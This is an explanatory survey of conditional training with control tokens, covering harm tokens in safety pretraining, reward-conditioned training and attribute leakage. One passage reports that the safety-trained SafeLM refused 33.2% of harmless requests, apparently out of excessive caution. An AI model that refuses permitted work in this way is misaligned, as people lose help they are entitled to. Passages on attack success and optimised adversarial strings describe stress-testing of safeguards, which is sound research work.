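*Safety Pretraining* trains a model to predict a harm token from the text, as it would any other token, whereas in the experiments so far a user sets the token and the model writes accordingly. It inserts harm tokens at random positions in unsafe training text, equal in number to 5% of the text's length, and never in safe text. During generation, a program reads the harm token's probability to estimate whether the text so far is harmful. If the model has learned the frequencies well, this probability should be about 5% when the text is certainly harmful and about 2.5% when it is equally likely to be harmful or safe.

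The online essay *How to Control an LLM’s Behavior (why my P(DOOM) went down)*, a response to Korbak and colleagues, proposes something similar for deceit, crime and the pursuit of power. It suggests monitoring the probability of a "deceit" token as a warning before blocking the token. It also argues that labelling deceit in old text should be easier than catching a deceptive AI, because the people who wrote the text weren't trying to fool the classifier. The essay concedes that skilled attackers could probably still find prompts that the model misjudges, and that changing a label requires another expensive round of pretraining.

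*Safety Pretraining* acts on the warning with a method called Safe Beam Search. At each step, the program does the following:

1. It extends every partial reply with several likely next tokens.
2. For each extended reply, it computes the probability that the harm token would come next.
3. It discards the half of the replies with the highest probabilities.
4. From the rest, it keeps the replies that the model considers most likely overall.

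This is a rough version of Bayes' rule for a single step. The exact rule would multiply the probability of each next token by the chance that the resulting text is safe, whereas the search drops the options whose chance of being safe is below the median. Because this cutoff is relative, the search still keeps half of the possible replies to a dangerous request even if all of them are harmful.

*Beyond Safe Data* puts a written safety label after each passage of training text and, if the label is "unsafe", follows it with an end-of-text marker. The model should therefore stop generating after it labels its own passage as unsafe. The answers used for fine-tuning contain the same labels, so that the model keeps this behaviour.

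### How much the harm token adds

SafeLM, the 1.7-billion-parameter model in *Safety Pretraining*, differs from an ordinary model in much more than its harm token. Another language model rewrote unsafe web pages to explain their dangers, turned the worst pages into conversations in which an assistant refuses a request, and wrote moral lessons based on those conversations.

To test how well the effects last, the researchers fine-tuned each finished model on school mathematics problems. Such training has nothing to do with safety, but it often weakens a model's refusals. They then measured attack success, the share of harmful requests that the model fulfils. These are the results without the harm token:

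| Pretraining data | Attack success, % |
|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8 |
| Only text with the safest score | 43.8 |
| Safest text and rewritten pages | 33.6 |
| The same with refusals | 25.1 |
| The same with moral lessons | 20.0 |

The second row is evidence against deleting unsafe text, since the model trained on only the safest text fulfilled more harmful requests than the one trained on all of it. The researchers suggest that it hadn't learned how to respond to unsafe patterns because it had never been trained on them.

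Adding the harm token as well reduced attack success to about 8%. The new data therefore account for about 19 points of the total reduction and the token for about 12. The token's share probably includes the effect of the search, because the search uses the token during generation.

*Safety Pretraining* also reports that attack success was about 30% when the harm token appeared only in fine-tuning, and concludes that the token has to be in the pretraining data. But that model had ordinary pretraining, so it also lacked the rewritten pages, the refusals and the moral lessons, and the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the token.

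| Pretraining data | Attack success without the harm token, % | Attack success with the harm token, % |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 38.8 | About 30 (token in fine-tuning only) |
| With the new safety data | 20.0 | About 8 (token in pretraining and fine-tuning) |

The late token lowered attack success by about 9 points and the early one by about 12, each compared with a model trained on similar data without the token. The late token therefore prevented about a quarter of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, and the early one more than half. Early tagging still looks better, but most of the difference between 8% and 30% could come from the new data. Confirming this would require a model trained on ordinary data with the harm token from the start, which the paper does not include.

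Some of SafeLM's safety may also come from excessive caution. SafeLM's developers tested it on 300 harmless requests about sensitive topics and found no loss of helpfulness. But when Minder and colleagues tested it, it refused 33.2% of harmless requests, compared with 13.6% to 17.2% for their own models of the same size. When they replaced SafeLM's fine-tuning with their own, refusals of harmless requests fell to 17.3%, but attacks succeeded more often.

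### When to start

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, tested the timing of these interventions using the data and harm token from *Safety Pretraining*. They trained models, also with 1.7 billion parameters, on 600 billion tokens. They introduced the safety data and the harm token at the start, after 20% of training, after 60% or never. Until then, each model saw only safe text.

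The best time to introduce the harm token depended on how the model generated its replies. With Safe Beam Search, the models that had the token from the start of pretraining were the safest, both before and after fine-tuning. With ordinary sampling, introducing it after 20% or 60% of pretraining was often better, and 20% was best once the models had also trained on mathematics. The models that saw only safe text throughout pretraining were the least safe before fine-tuning, which agrees with the earlier result on deletion.

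Sam and colleagues think the search benefits from introducing the harm token early because it relies on accurate probabilities for that token, which improve with more training on it. In support, they found that simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activity separated safe from harmful text best when the token had been present from the start. However, introducing the token after 20% or 60% of pretraining made the search work better against nonsense strings that an attack program had optimised for each model. With an early start, models using the search also refused slightly more harmless requests, although the answers they did give were more often helpful.

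These results don't contradict those of Korbak and colleagues, because Korbak's late-starting models had already learned to imitate toxic text without tags, while those of Sam and colleagues had been trained only on safe text. In both studies, the early-starting models were trained on more labelled data. Sam and colleagues point out that their models did not consistently become safer with more of it, so the amount can't fully explain the effect of starting early or late.

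Minder and colleagues did hold the amount constant, though they used written reflections on the text instead of control tokens. One model with 3 billion parameters saw the reflections throughout pretraining, and another saw the same ones only near the end. The early model was 19 percentage points better at avoiding the risky choice in moral dilemmas unlike those in its training. The difference was only about 4 points in a smaller pair of models with less training. The late model resisted attempts to trick it into answering harmful requests as well as the early one did, or slightly better. If control tokens behave similarly, early tagging matters more for a model's general values than for its refusals.

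### When deletion is the better choice

Tagging leaves the harmful text in the training data, and a user who can choose the "bad" token can use it to generate more such text. This may be acceptable for insults, which anyone can write, but it is a much more serious problem for knowledge that could help someone build a weapon.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, studied deleting pretraining data as a way to remove knowledge, using medicine as a stand-in for harmful knowledge. Filtering out individual tokens removed as much medical ability as filtering out whole documents, and did less damage to other abilities. The method worked better in larger models. In the largest ones, it reduced medical ability as much as a 7,000-fold cut in training compute would have. With enough pretraining, it also worked despite errors in the labels.

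Rathi and Radford could still train the filtered models to respond as intended to medical questions. This weakens the argument that a model has to read bad text to learn how to respond to it, but medical text is not abusive, and the results from *Safety Pretraining* support the argument. Deletion is easier to justify when the aim is to remove an ability, while tagging is easier to justify when the model should keep what it learned but write differently.

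A developer can also combine pretraining methods with later ones. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) compares them to the layers of a cake, with tagged pretraining below fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Some developers still delete unwanted text from the pretraining data instead of tagging it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filtering out sexual content and sensitive personal information before pretraining, then training a separate model for safety and merging what it learned into the final model.

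## Numbers as tokens, from reading levels to reward scores

A "good" or "bad" token reduces a score to two levels, but specifying a text that a nine-year-old can read requires more. With enough levels, a control token can also represent a reward, and asking for the highest reward becomes an alternative to reinforcement learning.

### From a score to a token

The simplest method is to round the score. If a labeller gives scores between 0 and 1, ten tokens can each cover a tenth of the range. But real scores usually cluster, so some tokens may get hardly any examples. Using quantiles avoids this problem. The texts are sorted by score and divided into groups of equal size, as Fan and colleagues did with summary lengths. Each token then gets the same number of examples, but it stands for a rank rather than a fixed amount, so its meaning changes with the data.

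A developer can also write the number out in digits. A model that has learned that 4.1 lies between 4.0 and 4.2 can use examples of 4.0 and 4.2 to learn what 4.1 means. This doesn't always work, as Prabhumoye and colleagues found with exact toxicity scores. Some developers ignore the size of the number. Castillo and colleagues use features from another network as controls. Each feature's activation can take any positive value, but they count the feature as present if it is active at all anywhere in the passage.

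Researchers score the output and measure how far it is from the target. If the targets are grades 4, 6 and 8 and the texts come out at 5, 6 and 11, the errors are 1, 0 and 3, and the mean absolute error is 1.33. Squaring the errors before averaging them gives the mean squared error, 3.33, which counts large errors more heavily.

The choice of measure can change the ranking of methods. Jin, Dugan and Callison-Burch (2025), in *Toward Beginner-Friendly LLMs for Language Learning*, tested ways to make chatbots speak Japanese at one of five levels. When a simple prompt asked for the level, the squared error was about 2.2, equivalent to missing by one and a half levels every time. They also counted the share of words above the learner's level and applied a readability formula. The same method, which steers with a classifier during generation, came first on all three measures, but a different method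 came second on each. Jin and colleagues chose not to fine-tune with control tokens, partly because a developer has to fix all the levels before training.

### Reading levels and length

In *Taming CATS*, Hubarava and Gao (2026) used written numbers to control how far a model simplifies a text. They fine-tuned ten open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, training a separate copy for each attribute. Three attributes were readability formulas. The main one, the Flesch–Kincaid grade level, uses sentence length and syllables per word to estimate the US school grade a reader needs to understand a text. The other two attributes were ratios of the simplified text's length to the source's, one measured in characters and the other in words.

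The token, such as "FKGL=4.0" in angle brackets, opened the model's reply, and the simplified text followed. In training, its value came from a human simplification. The texts were medical sentences, sentences from public administration, Wikipedia sentences matched with Simple English Wikipedia, and news articles that editors had rewritten for children at several grade levels. These are the mean absolute errors of two Qwen models:

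| Texts | Grade level, 1.7B model | Grade level, 8B model | Length in characters, 1.7B model | Length in characters, 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 2.72 | 2.34 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Public administration | 1.22 | 1.03 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Wikipedia | 2.50 | 2.24 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| News | 2.43 | 2.35 | 0.26 | 0.27 |

The larger model was only slightly better. An error of two grades is less serious than it sounds, because a small change in wording can shift the formula's grade for a single sentence by more than that. Replacing "Under optimal conditions" with "If the conditions are right" in a sentence about an orchard, for example, lowers its grade from 12.3 to 9.5. On average, the fine-tuned models wrote text that was simpler than the source but harder than the target.

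Hubarava and Gao conclude that the models learned to control readability but largely failed to control length. The errors for length are small, but they are on a different scale from the errors for readability, and in three of the four datasets the simplified sentences are about as long as the originals. If nearly every target length ratio is close to 1, a model that copies the source will have a small error without controlling length. A model trained on such data will also have seen few examples of real shortening.

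The evidence for readability is weaker than the conclusion suggests. Hubarava and Gao compared two Llama models before and after fine-tuning. The error on grade level fell in three cases and rose in four, including both models on Wikipedia. The error on length fell in seven of eight cases, perhaps because the models learned to write replies about as long as the source. The Qwen models had the best readability results, but they have no such comparison because they often gave empty or garbled replies to this prompt format before fine-tuning.

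Cleaning the data did not help much. Hubarava and Gao removed the 10% to 30% of pairs in which the human version was no easier to read than the source. The 8B Qwen model then missed the grade level by a wider margin on all three datasets they tried. They suspect that the filter removed useful variety or left too little data.

### Asking for a high reward

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives rewards and learns to choose the actions that earn more. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, replaced this trial and error with conditional training on records of past games. Before each action in a record, they inserted the total reward the player earned from that point on. The model learned to predict the action from this number and the recent history. To play, the user sets a target total, and the program subtracts each reward it receives from that target.

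They compared the model with conservative Q-learning, a strong reinforcement learning method for fixed datasets. On nine robot-control datasets, where an expert scores 100, the model averaged 74.7 and conservative Q-learning averaged 63.9. On four Atari games, the model scored higher in two, slightly lower in Pong and far lower in Qbert (15.4 against 104.2).

Here too, developers can delete the worse data instead of tagging it. Chen and colleagues compared the two approaches on eight robot-control datasets. A model trained without reward numbers on only the best 10% of the data averaged 56.7, and the model with reward numbers averaged 56.1. The numbers helped much more when there was less data. In the Atari game Breakout, the model with reward numbers scored 267.5 and the one trained on the best 10% scored 28.5, evidently because mediocre play still taught the first model something about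 the game.

### Generating new examples and tagging them

Decision Transformer learns from a fixed set of records. Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Quark*, let a language model produce its own training data, in a loop:

1. The model writes continuations for a set of prompts. From the second round on, it does so under the token for the highest reward.
2. A reward function scores them. For toxicity, this was Perspective.
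3. A script adds them to all the earlier ones, sorts the whole pool by score and cuts it into five quantiles, each with its own token.
4. The model trains on texts from every quantile with their tokens, under a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

Repeating the loop can raise a text's frequency beyond the limit that the reweighting formula sets for a single token. If the top token labels a fifth of the data, one round can raise a text's frequency from 1 in 1,000 to at most 1 in 200. A second round that used only texts generated with the top token could raise it to 1 in 40. Quark's gains accumulate more slowly because it keeps the old texts in the pool and penalises drift.

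Lu and colleagues applied this to a large version of GPT-2 and compared it with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They generated 25 continuations for each of 10,000 non-toxic prompts.

| Model | Prompts with a toxic continuation, % | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 52.0 | 11.31 |
| PPO | 4.4 | 14.27 |
| Quark | 3.5 | 12.47 |

Quark matched or slightly beat reinforcement learning (PPO) here and kept the text more natural. Human judges rated each method less toxic than the other in 12% of comparisons, and they preferred Quark for fluency in 28% and PPO in 18%. Perspective supplied both the training reward and the toxicity scores in the table, so the human comparison is more reliable.

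In a version of the method that drew every sample from the original model, 18.3% of prompts still led to a toxic continuation, so most of the later improvement depends on better samples from the model being trained. Training on only the best quantile reduced the figure to 1.4%, but perplexity rose from 12.72 to 21.92 and the variety of word pairs fell by almost half. The poorer samples seem to stop the model from repeating a few safe phrases. Lu and colleagues also point out that a developer can delete the embeddings of the low-reward tokens before releasing the model, so that users can't ask for the worst text directly.

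### Several scores that the user sets

Quark has one reward, and its user always asks for the top level. *SteerLM* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gave each reply seven scores from 0 to 9, for quality, helpfulness, humour, creativity, toxicity, violence and inappropriateness, and wrote them as text, for example "quality:6,toxicity:0,humor:9".

People had rated about 49,000 conversations on these attributes. Dong and colleagues trained a labeller on the ratings and used it to rescore those conversations and score about 349,000 others. They then fine-tuned a 43-billion-parameter model to write each reply given its scores. Finally, in a step like one round of Quark's loop, the model wrote new replies with quality set to 9, the labeller scored them, and the model trained on the replies with the labeller's scores.

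GPT-4 graded the answers to 80 questions, and SteerLM's total score was 104.2% of ChatGPT-3.5's. The figure was 94.2% for an open model trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses a reward model built from people's preferences. SteerLM and the open model started from different base models, so the comparison doesn't show which training method is better. SteerLM's answers were also longer than ChatGPT's, averaging 1,906 characters compared with 1,193, and GPT-4 tends to favour long answers. Twelve human judges also preferred SteerLM to ChatGPT, but the margin was within the statistical uncertainty.

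Comparisons within the project are more informative. The same base model trained on the rated conversations without scores reached 79.7%, and adding the human scores raised this to 96.2%. Replacing the human scores with the labeller's later added 4.6 points, while the final round of new replies added only 0.5. Most of the gain from adding human scores probably comes from the model no longer imitating bad replies when the user asks for good ones, which filtering out the bad replies could also achieve.

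The scores worked unevenly as controls. On 100 prompts meant to provoke the model, raising the toxicity setting from 0 to 9 increased the average Perspective score from 0.063 to 0.104, which is still far from toxic. The humour setting worked more like a switch. When asked for a joke, the model told one at setting 9, but at 6 or below it replied that it didn't know any.

According to *HelpSteer2* (2024), the original SteerLM method doesn't explicitly make replies match the requested scores. SteerLM 2.0 has the trained model write several replies to each request, then adjusts their probabilities according to how well the reward model rates their match to those scores. The original may also be unstable. In *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024), a SteerLM-style model drifted far from its starting point and reached a very high perplexity, while a model conditioned on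 written comments did not. The researchers had changed the training procedure, so this is only weak evidence against the original.

### When a high score was luck

The main objection to asking for a high reward is that past attempts may have received it by luck. Suppose a gamble gives a reward of 10 one time in ten and otherwise nothing, while a safe choice always gives 5, and the past data contain 100 examples of each.

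| Payoff | Gambles | Safe choices |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 100 |
| 0 | 90 | 0 |

A model trained on these records and asked for 10 will always gamble, because every record that paid 10 was a gamble. It will earn 1 on average. If asked for 5, it will always take the safe choice and earn 5. More data of the same kind won't help, because the model has correctly learned which choice people made when they won 10, but the user wanted to know which choice pays best on average.

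Here a user could find the right request by trying several. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, give an example in which no request works. Suppose, for simplicity, that a good action yields a reward of 1 nine times in ten and a bad action does so one time in ten, with a reward of 0 otherwise, but 90% of the past choices were bad. In 1,000 attempts, the 100 good actions and the 900 bad ones each produced 90 rewards of 1. A model asked for 1 therefore chooses each action half the time and averages 0.5, although always choosing the good action would average 0.9. Asking for 0, the only other possible reward, would do worse.

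They prove that asking for a high total does work under three conditions. Actions must have almost fully predictable results, the past data must include attempts that reached the requested total, and the request must fall by each reward received. For rewards between 0 and 1 at each step, the gap between the requested total and the average result is then at most

ε × (1/α + 2) × H²

where ε is the highest chance that a step turns out differently from its predictable result, α is the share of past attempts that reached the requested total, and H is the number of steps. With one step and ε at 0.001, the gap is at most 0.012 if a tenth of the attempts reached the target. If only one attempt in a thousand did, the bound rises to about 1, which guarantees nothing. Even a little randomness matters for rare successes, because lucky attempts can make up a large part of them.

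Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, propose changing the label. Their method, ESPER, sorts past attempts into clusters that depend on what the player did but not on how chance turned out. It then labels each attempt with the average reward of its cluster. In the example, all gambles would get the label 1 and all safe choices 5, so a request for the highest label produces the safe choice. On a similar gambling task where the best possible average is 1, a Decision Transformer scored −0.02 and ESPER 1.0. In Connect Four against a randomised opponent, the Decision Transformer scored 0.80, ESPER 0.99 and conservative Q-learning 0.61.

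Even without luck, a model trained on total rewards generally can't combine the good parts of different attempts. If one attempt begins well and ends badly, and another does the reverse, neither total is high, so the model generally doesn't learn to join the good halves. Reinforcement learning methods that estimate the value of each step can join them. Brandfonbrener and colleagues found that conditioning on total reward did much worse than such methods in mazes where the program had to combine pieces of different routes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, still listed this problem as "the central limitation" of Decision Transformers.

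### When text generation avoids the luck problem

A single reply scored by a fixed program meets the condition that results be predictable. The model chooses every word, and although sampling involves chance, the same text always gets the same score. This predictability is why Lu and colleagues describe their setting as a one-step problem, and it helps explain why Quark could match reinforcement learning. Grade levels and length ratios also meet the condition.

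Human ratings are less safe because, if a random rater scores each reply once, the replies with a 9 will include some average ones scored by a generous rater. A labeller trained on many ratings can smooth out these differences, much as ESPER's averages do, and Dong and colleagues attribute their gain from predicted scores to this smoothing. But the labeller also makes errors. Requesting the top score will favour replies that it overrates, and averaging its scores won't correct this because it overrates the same replies every time.

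Multi-turn conversation breaks the condition because the model doesn't control the other person's replies. If the reward is whether a customer is satisfied at the end, the model may learn to imitate a careless answer that happened to reach a patient customer. Paster and colleagues list conversation among the tasks where the method is likely to fail, and they count missing information as a source of randomness. By the same reasoning, a reward for correct answers can lead a model to guess. Some answers tagged "correct" are lucky guesses at facts the writer didn't know, and a model asked for a correct answer may imitate the writer's confidence.

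### Asking for more than the data contain

The effect of requesting a score higher than any in the training data depends on the form of the token. If each level has its own symbol, training never adjusted the embedding of an unused level, so its effect is arbitrary. A number written in digits at least uses symbols that appeared in training. Decision Transformer multiplies the number by learned weights, so a higher request moves the input further in a direction the model was trained on. Chen and colleagues report that such requests sometimes worked, for example in the Atari game Seaquest. Their model had plenty of room to improve there, since it scored only 2.5 on a scale where a professional player scores 100.

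A requested reward can also fall inside the range of the training data and still have almost no examples near it. In one experiment, Brandfonbrener and colleagues surrounded a goal with a penalty ring, then collected data from random walks. Few walks, if any, gained more from the goal than they lost in the ring. The models conditioned on reward never learned to achieve a positive total reward, even though the task was deterministic. They did well when the reward instead increased steadily towards the goal.

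Published tests of text models mostly use target values that are common in the data. Hubarava and Gao removed the texts with the most extreme 1% of values at either end before training, so their reported errors don't cover unusually easy or hard targets. Dong and colleagues generated new replies using only combinations of the seven scores that already occurred in their data. Quantile tokens can't specify an impossible target, because every pool of texts has a top fifth. To get beyond the current top fifth, Quark has to generate better texts and sort the pool again.

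## Attribute leakage, when other properties change with the token

Attribute leakage is an unrequested change in other properties of the text when someone sets a control token. It happens because the token changes the probabilities of whole texts, so properties that went together with the attribute in the training data change too. The stereotyped replies under the speaker-gender tokens were one example.

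Attribute leakage is easy to confuse with two other faults. In trait leakage, a tagged, unwanted behaviour appears when its control token is absent. In the other, a formatting fault, the model prints its control tokens in the middle of a reply. A program can prevent this by blocking those tokens.

### How far a second attribute moves

Suppose that half of the training texts are polite, and that 80% of the polite texts and 30% of the others are formal.

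| | Formal | Informal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite texts | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Other texts | 15 | 35 | 50 |
| All texts | 55 | 45 | 100 |

An untagged model that has learned these data exactly writes formally 55% of the time. Under the "polite" token it does so 80% of the time, and under the other token 30%. In general, setting a token for attribute A moves any other attribute B from P(B) to P(B | A). The size of the move follows from splitting P(B) into its two parts:

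P(B) = P(A) × P(B | A) + P(not A) × P(B | not A)

P(B | A) − P(B) = P(not A) × [P(B | A) − P(B | not A)]

Here that is 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.3), or 25 percentage points. Rare tokens leak more because P(not A) is larger for them. If only a tenth of the texts were polite, the untagged model would write formally 35% of the time, and the "polite" token would raise that by 45 points.

Better training doesn't prevent leakage. A model that kept formality at 55% under the "polite" token would predict its training texts less well, so training pushes it towards leakage.

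Some leakage is harmless or unavoidable. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) suggests that sentiment and toxicity may be inherently entangled, because toxic text usually has negative sentiment. Few people would mind if a "non-toxic" token also made a model's text less negative, but they would object if it made the model stop mentioning gay people.

### When the labeller creates the correlation

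The link between two attributes may exist in the texts, or the labeller may have created it by using one attribute as a cue for the other. For example, 100 texts in a set of 1,000 might mention a minority group, with a tenth of the texts toxic whether or not they mention it. The labeller correctly labels all the toxic texts and 90% of the harmless ones that don't mention the group, but only 60% of the harmless ones that do.

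| | Labelled "toxic" | Labelled "non-toxic" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mention the group | 46 | 54 | 100 |
| Do not mention it | 171 | 729 | 900 |
| All texts | 217 | 783 | 1,000 |

The group appears in 10% of all texts, but in only 6.9% of those labelled "non-toxic" and 21% of those labelled "toxic". Under the "non-toxic" token, a model trained on these labels will mention the group about a third less often than the texts do overall, although texts about the group are no more toxic than others. Accurate labels would prevent this kind of leakage, but not leakage caused by a real correlation in the texts.

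Toxicity data seem to contain both labelling errors and real correlations. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, point out that crowdworkers unfamiliar with African-American English often mislabel it as toxic. Many toxic comments also target minorities, so words such as "gay" and "Muslim" appear more often in toxic text.

"Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices" tested four ways of making GPT-2 less toxic, which were further training on non-toxic comments; PPLM, which uses a classifier to adjust the network's internal activity; GeDi, which uses a second, smaller model to adjust the probability of each next word; and generating ten continuations and keeping the least toxic. On harmless tweets, PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 for those in White-aligned English and by 4.3 for those that mention a minority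 identity. Before any treatment, perplexity was about three times as high for tweets in African-American English as for equivalent tweets in White-aligned English, and GeDi at its strongest setting raised that ratio to almost 400.

Training on comments and testing on tweets probably caused part of the overall damage, but crowdworkers saw a similar difference between the dialects when they compared each treated model's continuations with those of plain GPT-2. They preferred GeDi for staying on topic only half as often when the prompt was in African-American English.

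*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* also tested PPLM, along with filtering the training data and the output. Before filtering, its model predicted Wikipedia sentences about female and male actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412. Filtering the training data raised the loss more for sentences about female actors. It also worsened predictions most for text about Hispanic Americans, which the unfiltered model had predicted better than text about European Americans.

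The same bias affects the evaluation. After the strictest filtering of the training data, 30.2% of the continuations that Perspective scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay". Human judges found that, after strong detoxification, most high-scoring continuations were harmless.

Small differences in loss don't rule out a large bias. If an output filter keeps every possible text with probability at least ε, it raises the loss per token by at most −ln(ε)/n on a text of n tokens. A filter that discarded nine out of ten texts about actresses would therefore add at most 0.023 per token to the loss on a 100-token text.

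Neither paper tested control tokens. Xu, Pathak and colleagues only predict that conditional models such as CTRL "will likely exhibit the same type of biases". The results on filtered training data are the best evidence for this, because tagging texts as bad should in theory have the same effect on the output as deleting them. A model trained with tags has still been trained on the texts that a filter would have removed, so it may handle prompts like them better, but we can't tell from these experiments how much better.

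### Remedies and their limits

The most direct remedy is to tag the second attribute as well. A user can then ask for text that is polite and informal. If the user cares only about politeness, a program can restore the original rate of formality by choosing the formality token at random, picking "formal" 55% of the time. But someone has to anticipate every attribute that might leak and find a labeller for it. If the formality labeller treats politeness as a sign of formality, some of the leakage will return. The model also has few examples of the rarer combinations. Here, only ten texts in every hundred are both polite and informal.

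Another remedy is to balance the data. *FAST* resamples training examples so that rare combinations have more influence, with weights inversely proportional to the probability of the label given the input. The same idea works for two attributes of the output. In the politeness example, each polite informal text would get a weight of 4.5 and each polite formal text a weight of 1.375. After weighting, 55% of the polite texts are formal, the same as in the data as a whole. But the model sees the same few rare texts repeatedly.

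The paper's main method generates the missing examples instead. It trains an ordinary model with control tokens and uses it to generate an output for each control token that an original example lacked. A classifier then discards the outputs without the requested attribute, and a new model is trained on the rest and the original data. The table shows how often the finished models' outputs had the requested attribute.

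| Attribute | Ordinary tokens, % | Resampled data, % | Generated examples, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of a news headline | 78.0 | 79.0 | 82.5 |
| Purpose of a sentence in a summary of peer reviews | 76.5 | 71.2 | 87.1 |
| Selling point of a search advert | 68.1 | 70.1 | 80.5 |

Resampling hardly helped, while generating examples clearly did. But these experiments dealt with correlations between the input and the attribute. Generated examples are less promising against leakage between two attributes of the output, because the first model leaks too. Most of the polite texts it writes will be formal, and a classifier that checks only for politeness will keep them.

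A third approach changes what the model learns. Hu and Li (2022), in *A Causal Lens for Controllable Text Generation*, write the ordinary conditional distribution as

p(x | a) = Σ_z p(x | a, z) × p(z | a)

where a is the attribute and z stands for other properties that go together with it. Leakage enters through the last factor, since p(z | a) carries the correlation in the data. They replace it with p(z), the distribution of those properties in the data as a whole:

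p(x | do(a)) = Σ_z p(x | a, z) × p(z)

The notation do(a) means setting the attribute without regard to anything else. In the politeness example, this replaces 80% formality with 55%, just as choosing the formality token at random does. The network infers z from the text, so z doesn't have to be a list of labels. The network needs labels for the correlated properties on only 1% to 5% of the examples. In tests on data with strong correlations, Hu and Li report more accurate control and less bias than with ordinary conditional models.

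A training text already reveals its attribute, so the network can store that information in z and ignore a. Hu and Li counter this partly with a classifier that checks whether the output has the requested attribute, but they warn that the classifier may have learned the same correlation.

The formula also assumes that writers don't use z to express the attribute. If people write formally to be polite, holding formality at 55% makes the text less polite. The correlation alone can't show whether people do this, so the developer has to decide.

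When the leakage comes from the labeller, repairing the labels makes more sense. *CFL* (Madhavan, Garg and colleagues, 2023) scores each word by how much a sentence's toxicity changes when other words replace it. In its example, Perspective gives a toxicity score of 0.92 to a sentence that calls people of one gender stupid. Replacing "stupid" lowers the score to 0.05 on average, and replacing the gender word only to 0.88. "Stupid" therefore gets a score of 0.87 and the gender word 0.04, and the method averages such differences over many sentences.

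Madhavan and colleagues use these scores to fine-tune a model without control tokens, but the scores could also serve as labels for tagging. Because the scores depend on the original classifiers, a group's name will still have a raised score if the classifiers rate harmless sentences higher when they contain it. For example, "women" still gets 0.11 for hatefulness.

### Combinations missing from the training data

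Tagging a second attribute helps only if the model can follow both tokens at once, including in combinations that are rare or absent in its training data. Ficler and Goldberg's film-review model did fairly well when one combination was left out of training, and later tests left out more.

Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Seen to Unseen*, gave each reply in a set of everyday conversations one token for its emotion and another for its function, such as asking a question or giving information. They trained on 18 combinations of the two and tested on six others. On familiar combinations, a model with CTRL-style tokens produced the right emotion 71.27% of the time and the right function 43.15% of the time. On new combinations, these rates fell to 67.34% and 33.50%.

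Their own model runs all the attribute values through a shared layer and adds a term to the loss:

−log [ P(r | d, c) / ( P(r | d, c) + Σ P(r | d, c′) ) ]

Here r is the human reply, d the conversation so far, c the correct combination of attributes and c′ each of several wrong ones. The term is small only if the reply is much more probable under the correct combination, so it penalizes the model for ignoring either attribute. On new combinations, the model's accuracy fell by only 0.41 points for emotion and 0.11 for function. This also suggests that the six test combinations weren't inherently much harder. Removing the extra term lowered accuracy on new combinations from 70.66% to 60.41% for emotion but barely changed it for function.

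The choice of missing combinations makes a large difference. *Benchmarking and Improving Compositional Generalization of Multi-aspect Controllable Text Generation* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2024) used four collections of reviews with two to four attributes each. CTRL's average accuracy per attribute was as follows:

| Combinations left out of training | Accuracy on familiar combinations, % | Accuracy on new combinations, % |
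|---|---|---|
| One | 78.89 | 75.09 |
| Half, chosen to differ as much as possible from the rest | 77.83 | 69.96 |
| As many as possible, while keeping every single attribute value | 77.87 | 65.94 |

When they left out a random half on one of the collections, the gap almost vanished. A random split is an easy test because it usually leaves each pair of values somewhere in the training data. The last row is closer to the case where two attributes nearly always occur together.

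Zhong and colleagues think that the model treats a new combination of attributes like the most similar one it knows. If all the positive texts about sport in its training data are in the past tense, it may respond to a request for one in the present tense with "The book sparked my love for sports." Here attribute leakage is strong enough to override the token for tense. The researchers tried to prevent this by rehearsing new combinations during training, which raised accuracy on them in 94.4% of cases, but by at most 3.64 points.

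Even so, CTRL held up better than methods that train a separate component for each attribute and join them afterwards. One of these fell from 85.54% to 49.52% when half of the combinations were missing. All these percentages come from classifiers and can change a lot depending on the test. *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles* (Lorandi and Belz, 2025) re-evaluated 12 systems, including CTRL, with the same data and several classifiers. Most results were worse than those first published.

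*Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens* (Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer method for combining tokens. It leaves the language model unchanged and trains only the embeddings of new tokens. Each token is trained to reproduce the model's output under a written instruction, such as "Answer in French". An extra "and" token is then trained on pairs of instructions to join two of them. It also worked for pairs that included a new behaviour and for three behaviours at once. Adding written instructions to the tokens improved the results further.

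Radevski and colleagues tested language, length, capitalisation and number of sentences. A program can check these attributes, and they mostly vary independently. Closely linked attributes, such as politeness and formality, would be a harder test. Each token is trained to reproduce the model's whole output under an instruction, so it should also reproduce any side effects of that instruction.

### Side effects of prompts and steering

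Instructions have side effects. In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) asked language models to rewrite texts and measured reading difficulty, formality, vocabulary variety and length, each on a scale from 0 to 1. They divided the error into miscalibration and side effects. Miscalibration is the error along the requested direction, as a share of the requested change. Side effects are the change at right angles to that direction, as a share of the total change.

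Suppose a text scores 0.3 for both difficulty and formality, and the user wants difficulty raised to 0.7 and formality left alone. If the rewritten text scores 0.6 for both, difficulty is 0.1 short of the requested 0.4 increase, so miscalibration is 0.1/0.4, or 0.25. Formality has moved by 0.3 and the text as a whole by 0.42, so the side effect is 0.3/0.42, or 0.71.

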